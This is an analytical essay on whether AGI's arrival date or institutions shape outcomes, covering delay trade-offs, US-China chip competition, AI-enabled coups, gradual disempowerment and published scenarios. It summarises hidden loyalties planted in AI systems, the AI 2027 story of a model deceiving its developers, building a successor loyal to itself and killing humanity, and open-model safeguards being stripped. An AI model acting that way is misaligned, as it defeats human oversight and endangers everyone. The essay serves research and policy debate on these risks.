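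The length of the wait depends heavily on background risk, which nobody can measure well. If that risk is 1 per cent a year, the 38-year wait falls to about 17 years. Two people could agree on every forecast and still want superintelligence to arrive at dates more than a century apart, because they disagree about whose lives count.

### Whether anyone would use the time well

All these calculations take the yearly fall in risk as given, but it depends on what companies and governments do. Amodei assumes that companies would use the added time to work on alignment and that society would use it to deliberate. Bostrom's advice assumes that whoever controls the first AGI would be able and willing to hold it back. In one version of his model, researchers keep testing the system, launch soon if it passes and wait longer if it fails. He acknowledges that the value of the tests depends crucially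 on whether decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is currently winning.

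Governments can quickly hold up AI products when they choose to. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models because of American officials' findings. Neither case shows that anyone used the extra time to make AI safer. According to La Nación, Anthropic says it has moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. These figures suggest effort, but they don't measure how far the risk of catastrophe has fallen.

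Whether a delay saves lives could depend on how well people use the time. At the current rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year delay. If the risk of extinction started at 20 per cent and safety work halved it each year, it would fall to 5 per cent, which is equivalent to saving more than a billion of the people now alive. If companies and governments wasted most of the time and the risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, to 19.6 per cent, that would be equivalent to saving about 33 million. The delay would then lead to more deaths than it prevented if a successful AGI could have prevented even a third of the 124 million deaths.

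## How the arrival date could change who holds power

Critics of the argument that institutions and ownership decide the outcome can reply that the distribution of power isn't separate from AGI's arrival date, because the date helps determine it. An AGI that arrives in 2027 would probably belong to one of today's leading American companies, while one that arrives in 2045 might belong to a Chinese company or a government project that doesn't exist yet. The speed of takeoff may also vary with the arrival date, and a fast takeoff would make it easier for a few people to take control of a country.

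### Automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026, compares three possible dates for the full automation of AI research, a narrower milestone than AGI.

If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, one of the current American front-runners will very likely build it first. Few governments, and few firms outside the software industry, will have made much use of AI by then, and no binding international agreement will cover the most advanced systems. AI will probably improve quickly through better software alone. This makes it more likely that one company or government will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all others.

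By 2035, AI at today's level or better will have had about a decade to spread, so officials and firms should be better at using it. The United States will probably still lead, but newer companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading companies. Forethought considers China and the United States about equally likely to be ahead by 2045.

A later arrival gives institutions more warning and more research to draw on. It also gives China more time to catch up and prolongs what may be an unusually dangerous period before superintelligence. AI could make it easier to engineer a pandemic years before superintelligence provides a defence. Great powers may also be most tempted to fight while each fears that the other will get superintelligence first.

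### Why a late arrival may mean a slower takeoff

Forethought expects takeoff to be slower if AI research is automated later. AI systems can speed up their own development by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories. Software can improve within days, but a factory takes years to build, and AI will probably automate the faster kinds of work first. If better software is enough for an intelligence explosion, the explosion could start soon and be very fast. If none has happened by 2045, that suggests software wasn't enough and that progress depends on slower industrial work.

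The other reason is that if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will take a long time to arrive and progress after it will also be slow.

Both reasons concern what a late date would reveal about AI. If AGI is far away because the problem is hard, we should expect a slower takeoff, but a government can't slow takeoff just by postponing AGI. Suppose that AI research is easy to automate, and that a treaty delays its automation from 2028 to 2040. The research would be no harder to automate in 2040, and there would be far more chips on which to run automated researchers, so takeoff could be faster than it would have been in 2028.

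### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who has seized a country has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the ministries, and engineers to keep the electricity on. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails, even when courts and parliaments can do nothing to stop it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the people who might have refused.

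Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a plot to seize power needs 100 people, each has a 95 per cent chance of going along with it, and any refusal would stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is 0.6 per cent. If AI reduces the number needed to five, the chance rises to 77 per cent. Real people influence one another's decisions, so the true odds would differ, but fewer people would be able to stop the plot by refusing.

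Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which control of AI could give a small group this kind of power:

- The head of a government or company could openly deploy AI systems that obey him personally, whatever the law requires.
- Someone involved in building a system could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would keep after armies and ministries had adopted it.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

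The recommended safeguards take time to build. Researchers have barely begun to develop reliable ways for auditors to find hidden loyalties in AI models. Legislators have to decide what military AI may do and whose orders it should refuse, and armed forces then have to buy and test systems that follow those rules. Courts, parliaments and rival companies need their own access to capable AI and staff who know how to use it. Companies have to secure their models so that no insider can secretly alter them.

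Little of this could be ready by the end of 2027, but much of it could be ready by 2035 or 2045 if governments and companies started early. However, a later arrival could also make a coup easier. Armies today consist almost entirely of people, but by 2045 machines may do much of the fighting, and a plotter would then need fewer soldiers. Governments would therefore benefit most from rules adopted before they automate their armies, whenever AGI arrives. People could also lose influence gradually, without anyone seizing power.

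### How long the American lead could last

The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The American and British governments judged that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was probably about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

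The gap looks much smaller when it is measured by test scores. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. A lag of half a year can produce a difference that small, because a model six months older may score almost as well on many tests. The lag in time is probably the more useful measure for questions about power, since even a short lead could be decisive if takeoff is fast.

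The American lead comes largely from chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and makes about 50 times as much. Based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind. Chinese laboratories close roughly half of the gap by training their own models on the answers of stronger American ones, a method called distillation. Anthropic, which competes with these laboratories and would gain from tighter restrictions on them, also attributes their lag to a shortage of computing power.

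The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that this advantage will last through 2028. It estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 per cent. Even if China put most of its share into a single national project, that project would have 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the leading American company.

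They are less confident about later dates, and accept that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, partly because it has more electricity and may by then make its own advanced chips. Under the weak enforcement of export controls they describe, China could make significant numbers of these chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay this until the late 2030s. The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement could decide whether America's lead nearly disappears by 2030 or stays large until 2035 and beyond.

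How the arrival date affects who leads therefore depends on what governments do in the meantime. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power through remote access to chips and another fifth from smuggled chips. The president of Tencent, a large Chinese technology company, has said that its model training will slow. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. In the longer term, China's position depends on making its own chips and memory, which is going slowly. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, can use only a fifth of its output of HBM3, a type of memory that its South Korean rivals began shipping in 2022.

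A late intelligence explosion would probably also suit China better than an early one because China can expand its industry quickly, which is an advantage if progress then depends on building chips and machines. China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web, and Brookings describes national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and research. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) reports that China controls supplies of magnets and batteries that makers of robots and autonomous vehicles need.

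Some of China's other advantages are weaker than they look. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that abundant electricity can't make up for missing chips. She also cites research showing that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. But Qian is asking whether China would overtake the United States during a limited slowdown, so her evidence is much less useful for judging 2045. Stanford's index finds that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Over twenty years, that decline could matter more than how many of the researchers already in America stay.

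Expectations about when AGI will arrive have already affected the contest between the US and China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly and that whoever built it first would dominate. American policy then concentrated on slowing China by restricting its access to chips. If officials had expected AGI in 2060, they might have seen much less reason for the restrictions.

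### A rough estimate for each date

Forethought tried to combine these considerations in one calculation. Two of its researchers, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be on average if AI takeover doesn't happen. They made the simplifying assumption that nearly all the value lies in reaching a "near-best" future, so a comfortable but mediocre world scores close to nothing. Each of them then estimated four probabilities for each date:

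- **Power:** over roughly the next century, no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all the world's resources.
- **Catastrophe:** no war, pandemic or similar disaster does lasting damage to civilisation.
- **Values:** enough of the people with power start with values that would become very good ones after careful reflection.
- **Reflection:** those people don't fix their values too early, fall for corrupting ideas, or fail to strike good bargains with people who have other values.

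Each probability assumes the earlier conditions hold, so multiplying all four gives the chance that all the conditions are met. The researchers set a fifth term, the chance that a near-best future then follows, to 1 at every date because they had no strong view on how it would vary.

| | Mia, 2027 | Mia, 2035 | Mia, 2045 | Will, 2027 | Will, 2035 | Will, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
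| Catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Reflection | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Product** | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |

Mia's score for 2035 is 0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55, or 0.275. The note gives her 2045 score as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to about 0.157. Her 2035 future is therefore about 1.75 times as valuable as her 2045 one, rather than the note's 1.93 times. Will's recalculated 2045 score also differs slightly from the printed 0.043, and his 2035 future is about 1.62 times as valuable as his 2045 one. The 2035 future is 1.31 times as valuable as the 2027 one by Mia's estimates and 1.56 times by Will's.

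Mia and Will therefore both prefer the middle date, mostly because of improvements in values and reflection. Power and catastrophe contribute little directly. Moving arrival from 2027 to 2035 improves the power figure by only 5 per cent for Mia and 8 per cent for Will, and makes the catastrophe figure slightly worse.

Forethought nevertheless names extreme concentration of power as the main drawback of an early date. The two claims are compatible if concentration also does harm indirectly. For example, control by 100 people would not count as extreme under the note's definition, but it would leave fewer powerful people who might have good values. Still, the result depends mostly on the two probabilities with the least evidence. Mia calls her figures for both "illegible guesses", and Will says he is particularly unsure about reflection.

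### What the estimate says about institutions

As in the invented example of weak and strong institutions, the arrival date matters in this calculation only because of what it affects, in this case who has power, what those people value and how well their institutions work. Someone who thinks institutions decide the outcome could accept the whole method and dispute only how much the date changes the probabilities.

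Mia's and Will's scores differ from each other far more than either's score changes with the date. At any given date Mia's score is between 3.7 and 4.8 times Will's, while changing the date changes her score by a factor of at most 1.75, and his by less. Most of the gap between them comes from their probabilities for values, such as 57 and 16 per cent in 2027, so it doesn't show that institutions matter more than the date. Will gives some weight to the view that only people who are already broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism, which says we should do whatever brings about the most wellbeing overall, have good enough starting values. The disagreement about values is mainly about ethics and human nature, and it would remain if both researchers agreed on every fact about laws, companies and governments.

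Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same estimates made on another day, could easily have made 2027 the best date. For example, if Mia lowered her 2035 figures for values from 65 to 60 per cent and for reflection from 55 to 45 per cent, her 2035 score would fall to 0.207, just below her score for 2027. Will's scores for 2027 and 2045 are only 4 per cent apart.

The calculation also leaves out AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is probably less likely if AI research is automated later. Including it could make 2045 a better date than 2027. If the risk of takeover were 40 per cent in 2027, it would have to be below about 20 per cent in 2045 for the later date to be better overall using Mia's scores, or below about 38 per cent using Will's.

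### The assumptions about China

Mia's estimates of the risk of extreme power concentration depend heavily on China. She gives rough figures for the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage, and for the risk of extreme concentration if it does. The last row of the table changes one assumption, keeping China's chance at 10 per cent and giving the difference to the United States.

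| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| The United States gains one | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| Risk of extreme concentration if China does | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Risk if the United States does | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| **Overall risk** | **24%** | **21%** | **27%** |
| *Overall risk if China's chance stays at 10%* | 24% | 13% | 10% |

Under Mia's assumptions, the risk is highest in 2045, when her inputs imply 27 per cent, which she rounds to 25. If China's chance of leading didn't grow, the risk would fall at each later date. If her figures for values and reflection also stayed at their 2035 levels, the score for 2045 would be 0.305, slightly above the 0.300 for 2035, and the middle date would lose its advantage.

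Forethought gives no evidence for the 50 per cent risk under a Chinese lead. Mia keeps that figure constant for eighteen years but lowers the American risk by two thirds because takeoff is slower and the world is better prepared. Those changes might also reduce the Chinese risk. If it fell in the same proportion, the overall risk in 2045 would be about 10 per cent. But one party already controls the Chinese state, and a slower takeoff would not by itself give anyone else a share of power.

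No one can say much about how China or the United States will be governed in 2045. Xi Jinping, born in 1953, would turn 92 that year, so China would very probably have a different leader. American institutions could also weaken, which would make an American lead more dangerous than Mia assumes. A Chinese lead might even be better in some ways. Will mentions Mia's argument that a state with tight control over information might protect people better from harmful ideas spread by AI.

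Both researchers also think some country will very likely gain a decisive strategic advantage. If AI research is automated in 2027, Mia's figures for this add up to 95 per cent and Will gives 90 per cent. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, have little reason to accept such high numbers. If the chance were 20 per cent at every date and Mia's other assumptions held, the risk of extreme concentration of power would be between 5 and 7 per cent whether AI research was automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

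## Whether existing institutions would survive AGI

The argument that institutions decide the outcome assumes that good institutions would keep working after AGI arrives. A country could enter the transition with free elections, honest courts and nobody plotting a coup, and still end up with a government that ignores its citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a substantial risk of this even if AI improves steadily and no AI system tries to seize power.

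People can rely on AI without losing influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. If a ministry lets AI set hospital budgets, voters keep their influence as long as they can still make the ministry change the rules.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep governments and markets working for them in two ways. People act deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They are also useful, which gives firms and governments a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues suspect usefulness matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

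Firms make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. If AI becomes better and cheaper at most jobs, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. As wages shrink, more of the economy will produce what AI systems and their owners need, such as data centres. In the milder version, people still get richer but have less say over what the economy does. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

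Cultural beliefs and customs compete to spread. An ideology that ruined its followers would eventually have none left, which has limited the spread of harmful ideologies. That limit weakens if AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves. A small early example is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in another company's model.

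Governments need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the ministries, and this need helped push them towards public schooling and wider voting rights. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken it:

- **Taxes:** if AI companies pay most of the tax, a government gains less from having a skilled and productive population.
- **Security forces:** as in a coup, machines could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. Rulers would also no longer have to avoid enraging the families they recruit from, and better surveillance would make protests easier to stop.
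- **Law:** if AI drafts laws and helps decide cases, the rules may become too complex for people to understand or challenge without AI.

Elections could continue throughout, with politicians mostly approving whatever their AI advisers recommend.

### How one loss leads to another

If wages collapsed, voters could try to replace them by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then have enough money, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them for taxes. A later government could cut the payments without losing much. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the solution to the economic problem works only as long as the political system does.

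AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against the tax, as tobacco companies did to protect their sales. The public might turn against the payments for other reasons. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, suggested to 80,000 Hours that people may come to think it irresponsible to support a "legacy human" with resources that could run millions of virtual beings who are more sympathetic.

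A country could limit AI to preserve its citizens' influence, but it might then fall behind countries that didn't. The most powerful economies could end up being those where citizens have the least influence.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, more hopefully predicts that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners offer some support for this. Most no longer work, yet *The Political Quarterly* describes ageing democracies that increasingly put the needs of the elderly ahead of future economic performance. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs. But these states still need workers, soldiers and officials, many of whom are pensioners' own children, so pensioners' success is weaker evidence of what would happen in a state that needs hardly anyone.

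### Income from AI and income from oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a government funded by AI with one funded by oil. An oil state needs enough workers to extract and ship the oil, but it earns little extra from better schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because it could also replace the oil workers, the officials and the army. Rulers who depend on oil also have a reason to develop the rest of the economy, because oil eventually runs out and AI doesn't.

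They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. In the ownership example based on Korinek and Suh's model, wages fall from 65 per cent of all income before AGI to 5 per cent after full automation. A government that taxed all income at one rate would then get 95 per cent of its revenue from capital.

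Revenue alone doesn't determine how a government behaves, though. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway is among the world's richest countries and Congo among the poorest.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and both had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Given Oman's fall in child deaths, *Position: Token Taxes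 Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is wrong to name it among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

Oman's rulers apparently spent money on their people because they feared an uprising, even though they didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would have the same effect after AGI, when surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make an uprising hopeless. They put more hope in democracy and in AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* on the forum LessWrong, one reader doubts that such AI would delay full automation by much.

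### What Norway shows

Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption, when it found oil in the 1960s. It saved much of the income in a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. A good government can therefore receive an enormous windfall and share it for decades.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites the public funds of Singapore and Abu Dhabi, and suggests that governments could build similar funds from AI by charging royalties on scarce computing power or buying shares in infrastructure. Abu Dhabi is not a democracy, so a government can evidently build public wealth without giving the public much power.

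Norway's success is hard to attribute to institutions alone. A reader commenting on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that Norway and Congo differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove anything. The statistical studies of resource windfalls are better evidence because they compare many countries.

A bigger problem with the Norway comparison is that oil never made Norwegians unnecessary. They still do the country's work, pay most of its taxes and staff its police, army and ministries. Norway shows what a windfall does to a good government that needs its people, but not what happens when a government doesn't need them, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues.

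Norway also had a strong bargaining position because companies that wanted its oil had to ask for access to its seabed. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out that AI companies instead present themselves as bringing the resource to each country. A government that rents AI from a foreign company has no comparable resource to license and may find it much harder to claim a share of the profits. The American government is better placed because it can tax several of the leading companies directly.

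### A model of institutional decay

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to estimate how long the decline would take. Policy myopia means attending to visible crises while neglecting slower and more serious problems. Sahoo expects AI systems that promote whatever attracts attention to make this worse. Governments would move their experts from prevention to emergencies, human deliberation would start to look slow and expensive, and officials would hand more decisions to AI. With less practice, officials would become less able to challenge its recommendations, so they would delegate still more. The AI systems would keep pursuing the values their designers originally gave them, even after people's values had changed.

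The model measures officials' capacity to question and change what AI recommends:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δ × share of decisions delegated − α).

Here δ is the yearly loss from delegating every decision, and α is a further loss that applies only when officials don't use their capacity. Sahoo reports when capacity falls too low to feasibly rebuild, but gives no number for that threshold. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to a government that delegates everything and never uses its own capacity.

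| δ | α | Sahoo's time to threshold | Time to lose half of capacity | Time to lose nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 40–50 years | 13.5 years | 45 years |
| 8% | 9% | 15–20 years | 3.7 years | 12 years |
| 15% | 15% | 8–12 years | 1.9 years | 6.5 years |

These dates depend on the chosen rates and where the threshold lies. Sahoo bases the rates on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and fading skills, since nobody has data on governments that use AGI. The figure of "15 to 20 years" is therefore an assumption, not a forecast based on measurement.

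Sahoo argues that only the timing is uncertain, because capacity crosses the threshold at all three settings. But the formula has no term for rebuilding capacity, so capacity can only fall or stay level. If training restored 3 per cent of the original capacity each year, capacity at the middle settings would level off at about 18 per cent and never reach a threshold of 10 per cent. Whether decline is irreversible therefore depends on how well governments can retrain and rehire.

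Sahoo also uses American budget figures as a historical check. Adjusted for inflation, spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered from the financial crisis. This may show that emergencies crowd out prevention, but it comes from one country and is weak evidence about AI. Sahoo also reports that prevention made up about 52 per cent of all federal spending in 2024, which can't be right, because the federal government spends several trillion dollars a year.

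### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that a smooth decline is unlikely because people would notice it and fight back. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. Losing a job to AI might reduce a worker's influence, but it might also lead them to join a union or vote for a party that restricts AI.

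Workers have often resisted new machines. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the workers displaced by earlier automation. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has displaced.

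He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's worker protections might soften the effects of job losses, while China's Communist Party could control how firms use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to erode such differences, but they don't show that this would happen everywhere.

Jedlička's argument gives good reason to doubt any single path, though it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that a government that suppresses a revolt may emerge stronger. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, automated police might be able to contain it, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Automation could also weaken strikes, which work only while employers need the strikers.

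### When the erosion would start

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions could start to weaken before AGI exists. If students expect AI to do accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will spend less on teaching them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of whether today's chatbots distort people's beliefs, values or actions, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone.

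A later AGI would help institutions only if people stayed necessary in the meantime. Suppose AGI arrives in 2045 instead of 2030. If AI progress stalls for most of those years, governments will still need their citizens and will have time to pass laws. But if weaker AI steadily takes over work in offices, police forces and the media, institutions could be in worse condition in 2045 than they would have been in 2030.

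For Drago and Laine, the danger comes mainly once AI can replace most workers, so the years before then are a chance to build institutions like those Norway had before its oil. The proposal for token taxes, which are taxes on AI use, has a similar deadline because governments should pass them while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. In Sahoo's model, institutions start to decline when officials delegate decisions to AI, whatever year that happens. A law that reserved important decisions for people could then protect institutions more than a delay in AGI would.

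Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society that people bring about because they expect AI to transform the world, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. This change could come before AGI, and could delay or prevent it. He doesn't predict when it might happen. Extra years before AGI would give opponents of AI more time to organise, but they would also give the industry more time to gain employees, investors and political allies who want it to keep growing.

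## What scenario analyses show

Scenarios are detailed stories of how events could unfold from stated assumptions. Governments have long used them to plan for wars and attacks. Several groups of researchers have now written them for AGI, because nobody can rerun its arrival under different laws and compare the results.

Scenarios can separate the effect of AGI's arrival date from the effect of institutions only if they vary one and hold the other fixed. Suppose that in one story AGI arrives in 2028 under weak laws and a dictator takes over, while in another it arrives in 2040 under strong laws and everyone prospers. A reader can't tell whether the extra twelve years or the better laws made the difference. A third story, with strong laws in 2028, would help separate the two effects.

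### One vote in *AI 2027*

The best-known AGI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), holds AGI's arrival date almost fixed. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems gradually take over its research. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, may be pursuing its own goals. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, knowing that a Chinese rival is only months behind.

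In the "race" ending, the committee applies quick fixes and carries on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. The successor wins the government's trust, builds a robot economy and, in 2030, kills humanity with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers, who find that it has been deceiving the company. The company shuts it down, returns to an older model and builds new systems whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain still reaches superintelligence in 2028, only months later than in the race ending. People survive and grow rich, but a small committee controls the most powerful technology.

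The laws, companies and rivals are the same in both stories until the committee votes, so the scenario comes close to passing the test. But the stories diverge over a single decision that the same committee could have made either way, so they don't compare better institutions with worse ones. For that, the stories would have to differ in something that existed before the leak, such as a law requiring outside evaluators to approve each new system.

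The vote also matters largely because it gives OpenBrain a few months of slower progress to find out what is wrong with Agent-4, much as Bostrom recommends pausing once AGI exists. Someone who thinks a few months can be decisive could therefore cite the slowdown ending as easily as someone who thinks good decisions matter more than dates.

AI 2027 presents its race ending, which was written first, as the most plausible course of events. The slowdown ending was then written to show the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point, and AI 2027 says it is not a recommendation. Because survival was chosen before the path to it was worked out, the contrast between the endings is no evidence that slowing down would usually be enough.

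The dates in the story have changed more than its plot. Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. His group, the AI Futures Project, has since moved its forecast earlier again. Sarma and colleagues consider the difference between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence", because governments should be preparing in either case. Yet they warn that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time under the shortest timelines. For preparations that take three years, the difference could therefore matter a good deal.

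*AI 2027* also combines an early date with very fast progress afterwards. A version with the same date but slower progress would give the committee more than one chance to correct its mistake.

### Five futures from a European think tank

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment largely stop, to an intelligence explosion. Each scenario has two endings.

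*The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' web edition, describes the two variables behind the scenarios. The first is whether AI research automates itself and quickly leads to general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and produces narrower tools. The second is whether one dominant actor develops advanced AI or several compete. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that neither variable is precisely defined and that they placed the scenarios only approximately.

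The scenarios do not vary AGI's arrival date. The first variable combines how fast AI improves with how capable it becomes, so a "gradual" scenario is one in which AI stays limited, not one in which AGI arrives in 2045. The second variable is who controls AI, which is part of the distribution of power but does not cover the quality of courts, regulators and elections.

Four of the ten endings show how this affects comparisons. They come from two scenarios: *Plateau*, in which AI runs into technical limits, and *Big AI*, in which a few companies dominate.

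| Ending | Capability path | Who controls AI | Policy response | Result by 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plateau*: a bright winter | A huge training run in 2027 disappoints | Many developers, with cheap open models | Better cyber defences and international biosecurity rules | People have time to adapt, and access is wide |
| *Plateau*: decentralised mayhem | The same training run produces a reliable agent | Anyone who downloads an open model | Governments leave open models alone until attacks spread, then ban the largest | Mass hacking and a collapse of trust |
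| *Big AI*: the agent economy | Very capable agents that still need human oversight | A few American companies | The United States moves to restrict open models | Growth that leaves workers and ethics behind |
| *Big AI*: silicon blackmail | Same as above | Same as above | Same as above | Companies that even governments can't challenge |

Comparing *Plateau* with *Big AI* can't isolate the effect of AI capability. In *Plateau*, training data runs short, America heads for a recession, investors lose interest and a European company almost catches up with the leaders. In *Big AI*, computing power keeps driving progress, the United States controls the supply of chips and Europe stalls amid internal disputes. Ownership, regulation, the economy and the technology all differ between the two scenarios, so if people fare better in one, any of these could be the reason.

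The two *Plateau* endings make a better comparison because they share a history until mid-2027. The company FrontierAI then trains a model with five times more computing power than any earlier public model. Whether the training run succeeds depends on the technology, not on any government. If it fails, the scenario ends in the bright winter.

If it succeeds, a rival called OmniAI matches the result four months later and releases its model for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. By December a research group has removed the safeguards without weakening the model. Criminals and lone hackers then use it to attack small companies, shops and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open release of large models in 2028, but nobody can recall the copies already on the internet.

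In the story, the same governments with the same policies therefore do well when AI progress slows and badly when it suddenly speeds up. This is close to a test of pace with institutions held fixed. But the story has no ending in which the training run succeeds and governments ban open release before OmniAI publishes its model. That ending might turn out nearly as well as the bright winter, which would mean that the ban mattered more than the breakthrough. The dates in the story suggest that governments would have had only about four months to pass the ban.

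*Plateau* also has AI progress flattening by late 2026. At that time, however, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The scenario now looks unlikely for this decade, though its account of how an open model could escape control doesn't depend on the date.

### A security exercise in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop on AI and national security. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes how the organisers built the workshop's scenarios and what participants thought of them.

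The organisers began with three variables. AI progress could take five paths, from a stall to exponential growth. People could either control AI reliably or not. The most advanced systems could belong to many actors, a few or only one. These variables give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which the organisers selected five, all set in 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Can people control it? | Who has the most advanced AI | Main danger |
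|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | Barely better than in 2026 | Yes | Many companies | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
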